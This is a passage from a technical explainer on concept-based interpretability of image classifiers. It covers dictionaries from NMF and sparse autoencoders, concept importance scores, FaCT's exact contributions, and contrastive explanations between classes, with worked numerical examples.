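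- **Fidelity** removes random groups of concepts, always of the same size, and calculates the correlation between the fall in the logit and the sum of the group's importance scores.

Gradient times coefficient, integrated gradients, removal and RISE are all optimal on all three tests. The proof for deletion and insertion uses matroid theory, but the basic idea is that the logit is a sum of separate contributions, so for any n, the best n concepts to add are the n with the largest contributions. Any score that sorts concepts by contribution is therefore optimal at every step.

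For fidelity, the fall in the logit equals the sum of the removed contributions. A score that equals the contribution therefore has a correlation of 1 with it. The same is true if the score multiplies every contribution by the same positive number or adds the same constant to each, as RISE does. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains an additional factor of ½, which looks like a slip but doesn't affect the ranking.)

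Sobol indices are not on the list. Suppose three concepts contribute 4, 1 and −2, so the logit is 3. Deleting them in this order gives logits of −1, −2 and 0. Sobol indices rank concepts by their squared contributions, here 16, 1 and 4, so the −2 concept is deleted second and the logits are −1, 1 and 0. The logit rises after the second deletion because squaring removes the sign, which places a concept that lowered the logit above one that raised it. Another score, VarGrad, measures how much the derivative varies when noise is added to the coefficients. At this layer the derivative is constant, so VarGrad is zero for every concept.

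At the penultimate layer, an analyst can calculate each concept's contribution by multiplying its coefficient by vⱼ·w, without random masks or repeated runs of the network. However, the theorems cover only the logit of the reconstruction. The remainder that the reconstruction leaves out can raise or lower the real logit, and a high logit for one class doesn't explain why that class beat another.

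#### Which dictionaries the theorems cover

The theorems depend on the part of the network above the dictionary, so they don't require NMF. After its last block, a ResNet averages over grid positions and takes a weighted sum, so an SAE on that block also has exact contributions. The SAE's bias adds a fixed amount to the logit. Each grid position contributes its coefficient times vⱼ·w, divided by the number of positions.

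Scoring concepts is less convenient in vision transformers. If the logits come from the class token alone, patch activations after the last block don't affect them, so every concept in a patch would have a contribution of zero. An analyst can apply the dictionary to the class token instead, but this gives up the separate coefficients for patches. The other option is to use patches from an earlier layer, where later blocks can still pass their information to the class token, but then the theorems no longer apply.

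### Earlier layers

Many SAEs are trained on intermediate layers, where researchers expect to find patterns that the last layer has already merged. The layers above can respond to combinations of concepts. A wheel might raise the logit only if there is also a windscreen, or a second wheel might add nothing after the first. The logit is then no longer a sum of fixed contributions, so the proof fails at its first step. Fel and colleagues stress that their result holds only at the penultimate layer.

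The saturated example shows how much the scores can then disagree. It also shows that one number per concept can't describe everything, because the effect of removing one concept depends on whether the other is still there.

Fel and colleagues ran the three tests on their eight scores at four successive blocks of ResNet50. On average, the scores did better at later blocks. The concepts also differed between blocks, so the trend may not be due to the scores alone. The CRAFT paper gives another reason to expect this trend. The derivatives of large networks are noisy, and more layers between the concept and the output make them noisier.

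At any layer, the integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the logit of the reconstruction and the logit with all coefficients at zero, apart from errors in approximating the integral. The analyst can compare each score with this total. But the calculation uses activations in which every concept is scaled down, for example to 30% of its normal strength, and the network may never produce such activations from a real photograph.

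### Scoring thousands of concepts

Almost any score is practical to compute for a per-class set of 25 concepts, but some are impractical for a model-wide dictionary of 16,384. The table shows approximately how many runs of the upper part of the network each score needs for one image. It assumes the settings that Fel and colleagues used, which were 30 steps for integrated gradients and 32 samples per concept for Sobol indices.

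| Score | 25 concepts | 16,384 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times coefficient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 30 | 30 |
| Removal | 26 | 16,385 |
| Total Sobol index | 800 | 524,000 |

The gradient-based scores don't take much more computation because one backward pass gives the derivative of the logit with respect to the whole activation. Multiplying this derivative by each concept vector then gives the derivative for that concept.

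Sobol indices take so much computation that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could use only 4 samples per concept when they scored their model-wide dictionaries. Even this took more than 32,000 passes per image. Indices from so few samples are likely to be noisy.

An analyst can reduce the number of runs by skipping inactive concepts, since multiplying a zero coefficient by a random number leaves it at zero. A TopK SAE with K = 16 on a 7 by 7 grid can activate at most 784 different concepts in one image. Removal would then need at most 785 runs, which is manageable, but Sobol indices with 32 samples could still need about 25,000.

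Gradient times coefficient approximates the effect of removing a concept. It assumes the logit would keep falling at the same rate until the concept was gone, which is exact for a linear logit and wrong for a saturated one. A practical compromise would be to calculate it for all active concepts, then check the 20 or so with the largest scores by removing them one at a time. This would expose exaggerated scores but could miss a concept whose derivative is close to zero because another concept has already saturated the logit. Integrated gradients would be a better first step where saturation is likely.

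### Choosing which concepts to show

Nobody can take in an explanation with several hundred concepts, so the analyst has to leave most of them out. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that, in the networks they studied, covering 80% of the positive contributions to a logit took far fewer concepts than were active in the image. A large dictionary can therefore give fairly short explanations, though the number of concepts needed varied with the layer and the SAE.

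The 80% is a share of the positive contributions only. Suppose three concepts contribute 6, 3 and −5, so the logit is 4. The first concept makes up 67% of the positive contributions but 150% of the logit. Both figures are correct, so an explanation should state which total it uses. Showing only positive contributions would also hide the −5, without which the logit would have been 9.

A fixed cutoff can also hide a pattern that the dictionary has split across several concepts. If five narrow wheel concepts contribute 0.5 each and one lettering concept contributes 1, the lettering ranks first even though the wheel concepts contribute 2.5 in total. Adding the contributions of similar concepts before ranking would correct this, but the analyst has to decide which concepts are similar enough to combine. Per-class sets with few concepts have this problem less often.

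Other concepts appear in nearly every explanation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a small group that was active in every image they tested. They suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, since their SAEs have no bias that could store it. Deleting only a few of them at an early layer sharply reduced the network's accuracy, so they do affect its predictions, but they don't distinguish one image from another. An analyst could list them separately as a baseline and use the remaining space for concepts specific to the image.

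### Locating a concept in the image

CRAFT uses the derivatives of a concept's coefficient to locate the concept in the photograph, since the score for "jeans" doesn't show which part the network treated as jeans. The step from activation to coefficients is hard to differentiate because the coefficients come from an optimisation problem, not a formula. Differentiating through every iteration of the solver would take a lot of computation. Ignoring the non-negativity requirement would give a simple formula, but for different coefficients from those in the explanation.

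Instead, Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which relies only on the conditions that the finished solution meets. For non-negative least squares, every concept with a coefficient of zero stays at zero after a small enough change in the activation, except in borderline cases. For the active concepts, the remainder has to stay at right angles to their vectors. If V₊ contains only the vectors of the active concepts, this gives their derivatives with respect to the activation:

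(V₊ᵀV₊)⁻¹V₊ᵀ

In the earlier example, where the wheel vector (2, 0, 1) is the only active concept, this is (2, 0, 1)/5, which matches the coefficient (2a₁ + a₃)/5. The full method can also differentiate through the factorization, but explaining a new photograph requires only this part because V is fixed.

For the chain saw photograph, Fel and colleagues then drew the maps with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method based on derivatives. Methods without derivatives also work. They cover parts of the image, solve for the coefficients again, and record which parts made the coefficient fall when covered. Either way, the map inherits any weaknesses of the heatmap method.

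#### Coefficients for each patch

An SAE that works on patches needs no such calculation to produce a first map, because its coefficients already belong to separate patches.

This map shows where the concept is active, which may not be where it affected the prediction. In a ResNet's last block, one unit of a concept has the same effect at every position, so the map of contributions is proportional to the map of coefficients. At earlier layers, the effect can vary by position, so two patches may both have a coefficient of 2 for "wheel" even though only one affects the prediction. Multiplying each patch's coefficient by the derivative at that patch gives an approximate map of contributions.

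Vision transformers also make it harder to link a patch to its pixels, because a step called attention copies information between patches in each block. By a late layer, the activation at a patch of sky may contain information about a dog elsewhere in the picture. A "dog" coefficient at that position shows where the network stores the information, not necessarily where the dog is. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues argue that, for this kind of visualisation, the common practice of enlarging a convolutional network's low-resolution maps to the size of the image doesn't carry over to vision transformers. An analyst can check a map by covering the sky and the dog in turn and comparing how much the coefficient changes.

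### A network with contributions that add up exactly

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed FaCT to avoid approximate scores at earlier layers. It makes two changes so that the network's logits are exact sums of concept contributions.

The first change is to use B-cos layers. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a weight vector, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. A B-cos layer has no bias, and its weight vector ŵ has length 1. Its output is:

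(ŵ·x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

The cosine measures how closely the input aligns with the weights, and B controls how strongly the layer reduces outputs for inputs that point elsewhere. For example, with x = (3, 4), ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the product ŵ·x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

Multiplying x by the weights (0.6, 0) gives the same output. These weights depend on the input, but once the input is known, the layer acts as a weighted sum. A series of such layers, of any length, can therefore be combined into one weighted sum for each image.

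The second change is to put an SAE inside the network. In the usual approach, the SAE describes an activation while the network continues with the original. In FaCT, the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so there is no remainder that could affect the logit unnoticed. The SAE has no biases either, since a bias would add an amount that belongs to no concept. The logit of class c is then:

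logit of c = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + contribution of concept k

Each concept's contribution is its coefficient times its weight for this image, summed over all positions. The same method divides a concept's coefficient exactly among the input pixels, which gives a location map without a separate heatmap method. It also works between two layers with SAEs. In one example, an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a late "wheel" concept.

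Parchami-Araghi and colleagues froze trained B-cos networks and trained only the SAEs. From each image, they randomly sampled patch activations, favouring those that contributed more to the predicted class. This links the dictionary to the classification task, although the training objective is still reconstruction.

#### What an exact sum means

A concept's exact contribution can differ from the change in output that removing the concept would cause. In the B-cos example, the second entry of x has a weight of 0, so it contributes nothing to the output of 1.8. But if that entry were 0 instead of 4, the cosine would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the output to 3. The second entry lowered the output by turning the input away from the weights, and the sum of contributions doesn't show this. The contributions are exact for the weights the network used for this image, but removing a concept can change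 those weights.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether the contributions predict the effect of removing concepts. They used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, on eight images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They deleted concepts in order of importance according to three scores: FaCT's contributions, the plain derivative and Sobol indices. The logit of the predicted class and the overall accuracy both fell faster with FaCT's contributions, especially at earlier layers, where the other scores have no guarantee. The advantage remained when they kept the concepts that are active in every image, although the sudden early drop in accuracy disappeared.

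This is good evidence that the contributions identify concepts the network relies on, but the baselines were weak. The derivative can rank inactive concepts first, and deleting those changes nothing. The Sobol indices came from only 4 samples per concept. Integrated gradients and gradient times coefficient would be stronger baselines.

#### The cost of building the network this way

On ImageNet, adding the SAE reduced accuracy by less than 3% for the selected versions of all three architectures, including a vision transformer. The baseline was the same B-cos network without an SAE, so this figure excludes any difference between a B-cos network and a standard one. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the reduction was below 1% at the two later blocks of a ResNet-34. The DenseNet took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without an SAE and 108 to 112 seconds with one.

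The larger drawback is that FaCT can't explain a classifier already in use. If a company relies on a standard ResNet50, running the chain saw photograph through FaCT explains the prediction of a different network, which may reach the same label using different concepts. The company could switch to FaCT and get exact contributions for future predictions, but explaining the ResNet50's past decisions would still require approximate scores, unless the concepts come from the last layer.

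## Explaining a mistake and why one class beat another

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues explained why a ResNet50 misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". They interpreted the two most influential concepts as dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow. This explanation is more useful than a heatmap because it suggests a cause that could affect other photographs. The network seems to recognise shovels partly by the surrounding ground and clothes, and an analyst could test this with pictures of people in ski pants who have no shovel.

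However, CRAFT built these concept vectors only from images that the network had labelled "shovel". The set probably has no vector for a space suit, so non-negative least squares uses the closest vectors available and leaves the rest in the remainder. It would describe any image in shovel concepts, even a photograph of a teapot. The "ski pants" coefficient therefore shows that the astronaut's trousers have something in common with ski pants, but not that the network represents the two as the same thing.

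The explanation also covers only the "shovel" logit. ImageNet has no astronaut class, so no label was correct, but "shovel" still scored higher than the other 999 classes, including "ski" and "space shuttle". Ski pants may have raised the "ski" logit as well. To explain why "shovel" scored highest, the analyst has to compare it with another class.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one class rather than another. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a spout, which may be enough to explain why an image shows a teapot rather than a vase, though it doesn't fully explain why the object is a teapot.

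### Grouping images by their most important concept

A class-level view can show whether a mistake is part of a pattern. For this purpose, Fel and colleagues introduced the strategic cluster graph in 2023. They computed integrated gradients scores for every concept in every image of a class, then used a method called UMAP to place images with similar scores close together on a plane. The colour of each point shows the image's most important concept. They summarised each concept with two numbers:

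- **Prevalence** measures how often the concept is the most important one in an image.
- **Reliability** is the network's accuracy on the images where the concept is the most important one.

For the class "lemon", the concepts were the texture of the peel, the shape of a lemon wedge, green objects hanging on a tree and a pile of round, yellow objects. Peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the yellow pile was the most important, the network's accuracy was 40%. The other 60% were either images of something else that the network labelled "lemon" or images that people labelled "lemon" and the network missed, depending on whose labels were used to choose the images in the graph.

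The least reliable concept doesn't necessarily account for the most mistakes. Suppose peel texture is the most important concept in 90 of 100 images and the network gets 81 of them right, while the yellow pile is the most important in 5 images and the network gets 2 right. Peel texture then accompanies 9 mistakes and the yellow pile 3.

Fel and colleagues also used the graph to explain individual mistakes. The network labelled a cathedral roof "lemon" because of its wedge shape, and labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel texture. The second explanation is incomplete because oranges have that texture too, so it probably raised the "orange" logit as well. The texture helps explain why the "lemon" logit was high, but not why it was higher than the "orange" logit.

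### Why two per-class sets can't be subtracted

The analyst could extract a second concept set from images of oranges and describe the same photograph with both sets. Suppose "peel" has a coefficient of 4 in the lemon set and 3 in the orange set. The difference of 1 is meaningless because the coefficients belong to different vectors with arbitrary scales.

Converting the coefficients into logit contributions fixes the difference in scale, but the peel vector may still include some yellow in the lemon set and some orange in the orange set. The two sets also leave different remainders, so subtracting one set's contributions from the other's would compare two different approximations of the photograph.

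Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CRAFT to a photograph of basketball that a ResNet-50 had confused with volleyball. The concept sets for both classes contained a concept that looked like the floor, but CRAFT didn't link the two. This lack of a link may be one reason why CRAFT's concepts didn't help people predict a network's choices between two species of fox.

The subtraction works if both logits use the same concept vectors and coefficients. Let w_A and w_B be the last-layer weights of classes A and B, b_A and b_B their constants, and r the remainder. The difference is then:

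logit of A − logit of B = (b_A − b_B) + u₁v₁·(w_A − w_B) + … + uₖvₖ·(w_A − w_B) + r·(w_A − w_B)

A concept with a positive term favours A, and one with a negative term favours B. An SAE's bias adds one more fixed term.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses a similar sum, but to compare a photograph with an artificial baseline for which the network is highly uncertain. Each concept's contribution is the difference between how much of it the photograph and the baseline contain, multiplied by a fixed factor that depends on the class weights. This sum also has a residual.

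### A worked example: bus or taxi

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a school bus "taxi". Its activation is (3, 2, 1), and a shared dictionary contains (1, 0, 0) for "wheel" and (0, 1, 0) for "yellow". The coefficients are 3 and 2, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1). The class weights are (0.5, 1, −0.5) for "bus" and (0.5, 0.8, 0.9) for "taxi", and both constants are zero.

| Part of the activation | Bus logit | Taxi logit | Bus minus taxi |
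|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Yellow | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Remainder | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

An explanation of the "taxi" logit alone would list yellow (1.6) and wheel (1.5) as the two concepts behind the label. Both contributions are correct, but wheel raised both classes' logits equally, and yellow raised the "bus" logit more. Together, the concepts favour "bus" by 0.4. "Taxi" wins because the remainder favours it by 1.4.

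The remainder makes up only 1/14, or about 7%, of the activation's squared length, so the reconstruction would look good by the usual measure. But that measure doesn't capture the remainder's effect on the difference between the logits, which determines the label. The analyst can calculate this effect directly at the last layer and should report it next to the concepts. Here it shows that wheel and yellow can't explain the mistake.

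A third concept vector, (0, 0, 1), would move the 1.4 from the remainder into the list of concepts. If this vector represented the lit sign on a taxi's roof, the network might have mistaken something on top of the bus for such a sign. A set built only from images of buses would be unlikely to contain this vector, because buses rarely have taxi signs. A model-wide dictionary is more likely to include it, although sharing a dictionary between classes doesn't guarantee a small remainder.

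### Beagles and foxhounds

The formula requires the same vectors for both logits, but these vectors don't have to come from a model-wide dictionary. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, explained the difference between two classes using a set of ten NMF concepts from one of them. They scored the concepts with integrated gradients at the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, where the scores equal the concept terms in the formula.

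In their main example, they used the beagle concept set to compare "beagle" with "English foxhound", a similar breed that the network often confuses with it. One concept strongly favoured the foxhound, even though it came from images of beagles. Another was important for the "beagle" logit but much less so for the difference between the two logits. An ordinary ranking of concepts by their importance for "beagle" doesn't show either of these facts.

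Visser and colleagues also split each score into its effects on the two logits. For beagle and foxhound, several concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference. When they compared "beagle" with "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts favoured "beagle". This is consistent with the network having less evidence for separating beagles from foxhounds than from ridgebacks.

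In a test of the scores on 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts for each pair changed the difference between the two classes' logits more than removing random concepts did. It also had a larger effect than removing the two concepts with the highest ordinary importance, most clearly for concepts that favoured the competing class.

For this test, they subtracted the original activation's component along each concept vector, which avoids NMF reconstruction errors. But NMF vectors can overlap, so removing one direction may also remove part of another concept.

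Visser and colleagues warn against relying on the exact size of the scores, because NMF reconstructs activations imperfectly, and trust the ranking and signs more. In the bus example, though, even correct rankings and signs would not reveal the cause, because none of the concepts favours "taxi". Visser and colleagues used only class-specific sets and propose testing shared SAE dictionaries.

### Basketball and volleyball in one dictionary

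Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used concepts shared by all classes to analyse a mistake. Their FaCT version of DenseNet-121 had classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball. They calculated how much each concept contributed to the basketball and volleyball logits, looked at the twelve largest contributions to each, and selected six concepts to show.

Four of the six concepts contributed to both logits: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Of the other two, one contributed only to "volleyball" and one only to "basketball". Because the same jersey concept appears in both lists, the analyst can see that the classes share this evidence. With CRAFT, the analyst would have to judge by eye whether two jersey concepts were the same.

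The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but not why "volleyball" won. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues reported each contribution as a percentage of all positive contributions to its logit, and these percentages can't be subtracted either. Suppose the ball makes up 10% of a total of 20 for "volleyball" and 12% of a total of 15 for "basketball". The percentage is higher for "basketball", but the ball contributes 2.0 to "volleyball" and only 1.8 to "basketball".

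FaCT has no remainder, so subtracting one class's raw contributions from the other's accounts for the entire difference between the two classes. This is an advantage over the bus example.

The concepts that belong to only one class could explain the result, but they are hard to describe. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method to match each concept with a common English word, and the words for these two were "volleyball" and "basketball", which only repeat the class labels. The analyst would have to inspect the images and location maps to find out whether the "volleyball" concept responds to the net, the court or something else.

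For an ordinary classifier, an analyst can suppress concepts and measure the change in the difference between two classes' logits. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with an SAE on the final feature stage of an aircraft recognition network. Several concepts corresponded to recognisable parts of aircraft, but others mixed different patterns, and the location maps were coarse.

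### Which concepts would have to change

Removing the concept with the largest term in the difference doesn't necessarily change the label. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for minimal sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. The search can find combinations that removing one concept at a time would miss, such as two concepts that can each keep a logit at its maximum without the other. For misclassified images, it can also find concepts whose removal corrects the label.

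Checking every combination takes too long with a large vocabulary. Canizales and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that restoring a removed concept never changes the prediction away from the original label. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail when a concept favours a competing class. In the bus example, restoring yellow moves the result towards "bus", so it could change the prediction from "taxi" to "bus" if their scores were close.

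They also used CLIP to turn words chosen in advance into concept vectors. This makes the results easy to read but gives them the same limitation as TCAV's.

### A concept set for two classes

The analyst could also fit one set of concepts to images of both competing classes, in this case by running NMF on school buses and taxis together. Every concept would then have one vector, one coefficient and an effect on each logit, so the formula would apply. A set of 25 or 50 concepts is small enough to inspect, and patterns found in only one of the classes get far more weight than in a model-wide dictionary. In a balanced set of buses and taxis, the stop sign from the earlier example would appear in 5% of the images instead of 0.01%.

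The main weakness is that two classes may not provide enough contrast to separate the patterns within each class. Suppose the three entries of an activation respond to peel texture, yellow colour and orange colour, so that lemons have the activation (1, 1, 0) and oranges (1, 0, 1). With two concepts, the only exact NMF solution is these two vectors. A yellowish orange with the activation (2, 1, 1) is then one part "lemon" and one part "orange", and this explanation adds nothing to the labels. Separating the texture from the colours would again require images of other classes.

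In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) trained a linear classifier to separate activations that supported one class from those that supported another. They gave more weight to activations further on the chosen class's side of the boundary, then ran NMF to get six concepts for that class. They repeated this for the other class. This still produces two concept sets whose coefficients can't be subtracted from each other, but each set focuses on what separates the classes.

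They tested the method on two similar dog breeds, using a ResNet50 trained to resist small input changes designed to mislead it. When they extracted concepts for each breed separately, both sets showed mostly noses, eyes and ears. When they contrasted the two breeds, the set for "Alaskan malamute" also included grass and the tops of human heads.

To check the second finding, Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted a person into sixty images the network had labelled "Siberian husky". The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch of the same shape lowered both slightly, to 0.342 and 0.189, so covering part of the image doesn't explain the rise. But the person came from an image the network had labelled "malamute", and the cutout may have contained other evidence for that breed. Pasting in people cut from husky images would have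 been a useful control.

The method also depends on whether the trained boundary matches a difference that the network uses. Herdt and Otero Baguer moved the activations of one class towards another and checked whether the label changed. They counted a change only if the new class had an average probability of at least 0.1. With the best of ten step sizes, the label changed for 79.5% of the tested pairs in the robust ResNet50, but for only 34.3% in a standard one. At the last layer, the analyst doesn't need to train a boundary, because w_A − w_B already gives the network's own boundary.

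A two-class set also requires the analyst to choose the right competitor. When Herdt and Otero Baguer combined crops of the six original malamute concepts into one image, the network gave "Alaskan malamute" a probability of 0.14, "Siberian husky" 0.16 and "Eskimo dog" 0.37. A set built from malamutes and huskies might not contain the concepts that explain the higher probability for "Eskimo dog". With a model-wide dictionary, the analyst can compare the predicted class with any other class without extracting new concepts.

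## Getting class-level explanations from a shared dictionary

Unlike a per-class set, a model-wide dictionary doesn't specify which concepts belong to which class. Perhaps a few dozen of its thousands of concept vectors matter for "chain saw", but training doesn't identify which ones. To learn how a network recognises chain saws in general, an analyst has to find these concepts after training or include the classes in the SAE's training.

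Which concepts "matter" for a class depends on whether the word means correlating with the class or driving the classifier's output. A concept correlates with a class if it is more common or stronger in images of that class than in other images. It drives the output if removing it would change the class's logit. The asphalt under police vans correlates with the class, but in the ACE experiments it was not important to the class's score.

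### Counting active concepts

The simplest methods use class labels only to sort images. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 concept vectors, on activations from CLIP's image encoder. For each class, they counted the patches in that class's training images where each concept's coefficient exceeded a small threshold. The concepts with the highest counts represent the class.

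The counts measure how common a concept is within a class, which is weaker than showing that the concept correlates with the class. A concept that is active in nearly every image of the dataset will rank high for every class.

To test whether the highest-ranked concepts affect predictions, Lim and colleagues used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no training on the classes. CLIP converts the image and each class name into vectors and chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. The researchers replaced the activations near the end of the image encoder with the SAE's reconstruction, then switched off selected concepts.

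On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations and 64.82% with the full reconstruction. With every concept switched off, it was 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes. Switching off only the top concepts of each class reduced accuracy sharply. Switching off the same number of random concepts, or of concepts common across the whole dataset, had little effect unless the number was large.

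The random concepts are a weak control because only about 149 of the 49,152 concepts are active in a typical patch, so 100 random concepts would include fewer than one active concept on average. Concepts that are common across the dataset are a better control because they are active in many images. Removing them has little effect, which suggests that the class lists contain concepts that CLIP uses to distinguish classes. But the test removes all the concepts in a list together, so it can't show which ones matter.

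Lim and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping only a class's top concepts, and found that accuracy rose as they kept more. This result is less convincing because they presumably chose the concepts by each image's true label. For a photograph of a hen, they would have kept the concepts typical of hens, which removes evidence for other classes and so helps CLIP classify the image correctly.

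#### The same concepts with different predictions

A second experiment by Lim and colleagues shows the limits of counting. They compared CLIP before and after MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new set of classes by adding a few trainable inputs to its image and text encoders, without changing CLIP's weights.

On a dataset of flower species, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56% to 88% for the classes it was trained on, but the top concepts hardly changed. About 11 concepts per class ranked high both before and after adaptation, while an average of only 0.01 per class rose from a low to a high rank and 0.01 fell from high to low. Lim and colleagues concluded that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to classes in new ways. The main exception was a dataset of satellite images, where about four concepts per class rose to a high rank.

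Two classifiers can therefore have almost the same list of concepts for a class and still label many images differently. The list describes how the encoder represents the images, but not how the classifier turns those concepts into a label.

### Separating an object from its usual surroundings

*ConceptScope* also starts with labelled images and an SAE on CLIP, but it divides each class's concepts into three types. Target concepts, such as a sea turtle's shell, are needed to recognise the class. Context concepts, such as a forest, can appear with the class but aren't needed to recognise it. Bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in the class. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater, so "beach" is a bias concept for that class.

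To identify target concepts, the method uses a concept's coefficients to find its region in the image, then hides parts of the image and measures CLIP's confidence in the class. It calculates two ratios and averages each over the images of the class:

- **Necessity** is the confidence for the whole image divided by the confidence with the concept's region hidden.
- **Sufficiency** is the confidence with only the concept's region visible divided by the confidence for the whole image.

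Suppose CLIP's confidence in "sea turtle" is 0.30 for the whole image, 0.20 with the shell hidden and 0.27 with only the shell visible. The shell's necessity is 1.5 (0.30/0.20) and its sufficiency is 0.9 (0.27/0.30), so its average score is 1.2. If the confidence stays at 0.30 with the beach hidden and falls to 0.15 with only the beach visible, the beach's necessity is 1.0 and its sufficiency is 0.5, so its average score is 0.75. A concept counts as a target if its average score is well above the mean for the class. Among the remaining concepts, those whose average coefficient is at least one standard deviation above the mean count as biases.

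Hiding a region removes everything in it, not just the concept. If "brown" covers the same patches as a dog, hiding those patches also hides the dog's shape, so the colour could count as a target even if the classifier relies on shape instead.

The bias concepts matched known biases well. In the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets, each class has a misleading feature that often appears with it, such as a water background for waterbirds. When *ConceptScope* retrieved the ten images in which such a feature was strongest, all ten contained it, as with the best earlier methods. On the harder NICO++ dataset, 73 to 74% of the retrieved images were correct, compared with 60 to 67% for the best earlier method. The method also found unannotated biases, such as necklaces on mannequins and New York City in pictures of ice rinks.

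The earlier methods train a classifier and look for patterns in its mistakes, so they can miss a bias if no test image exposes it. *ConceptScope* looks for bias directly in the dataset, but it describes only what correlates with a class. The paper presents it as a tool for analysing datasets rather than for interpreting a model. Its confidence scores come from CLIP, not from the classifier that an analyst might want to explain.

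In a further experiment, the researchers divided test images by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average for the class, then measured the accuracy of 34 ImageNet models on each group. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, lower when only the target concepts were, lower still when only the bias concepts were, and lowest when neither was. This indirect evidence fits the idea that classifiers use both types of concept and depend more on the targets. However, a turtle photographed away from a beach may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as murky water.

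### Fitting a new classifier to the concepts

One way to find out how concepts lead to a label is to train a classifier that sees nothing else. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, did this in three steps:

1. They trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of images from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures.
2. They named each concept automatically. CLIP can represent words and images in the same space, so they compared each concept vector with 20,000 common English words and chose the closest.
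3. They trained a linear classifier on the coefficients, using the labels of the target dataset and an L1 penalty to keep most weights close to zero.

For a class-level explanation, Rao and colleagues averaged each concept's contributions to the logit over the images of the class. They could reuse the same dictionary for several datasets by training only a new linear classifier for each.

Limiting the classifier to concepts reduced its accuracy only slightly. With one version of CLIP, it reached 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's embeddings. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, both reached 55.1%.

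An experiment on Waterbirds shows that this classifier's output depends on its concepts. Rao and colleagues trained it with only five concepts per class, on pictures in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. They then tested it on pictures without this pattern. When they removed every concept that didn't describe a bird, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% overall and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land. When they removed the bird concepts instead, overall accuracy fell to 60.8%, but it was still 95.0% for landbirds on land, because the background was enough to identify them.

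The automatic names need checking. For a picture of a junkyard, one of the main concepts was named "toaster", which Rao and colleagues attributed to the corroded surfaces. Two concepts can also get the same name. The concepts for arch bridges and suspension bridges were both closest to the same word until the researchers added more specific terms to the vocabulary.

The L1 penalty can also make a list of important concepts look more definite than it is. Suppose "duck" and "pond" are always equally strong in the training images. The classifier can give a weight of 2 to either concept or a weight of 1 to both, with the same predictions and the same penalty. If "duck" is always slightly stronger, it needs a smaller weight to produce the same logit, so the penalty favours "duck" alone. The explanation then leaves out "pond", although "pond" is almost as informative.

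The larger limitation is that these explanations apply only to the new classifier, not to one already in use. FaCT, the network that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built around an SAE, has the same limitation.

### Grouping the images of a class by concept relevance

Averaging concept contributions over all images of a class can give a combination that no image has. Suppose half the flamingo images show the birds in water and half show them on land. The water images have contributions of 3 from "feathers", 2 from "water" and 1 from "red", while the land images have 3, 0 and 3. The averages are 3, 1 and 2, which match neither kind of image.

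Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore described each class with several typical patterns, which they called prototypes. For every training image of a class, they calculated a relevance score for each concept and collected the scores in a vector ν. Their preferred score is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors:

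p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each term describes one group of images. The mean μ is the group's prototype, the covariance matrix Σ describes how the scores vary around it, and λ is the group's share of the class. The strategic cluster graph from 2023 also groups images with similar scores, but a mixture model can calculate how likely a new image's scores are for its class.

Subtracting the nearest prototype μ from an image's relevance scores ν connects class-level and single-image explanations by showing which concepts contributed more or less than usual. In one photograph that a network had correctly labelled "flamingo", the water concept was more relevant than in the prototype and the red concept was less relevant, so the network had relied on the background more than usual.

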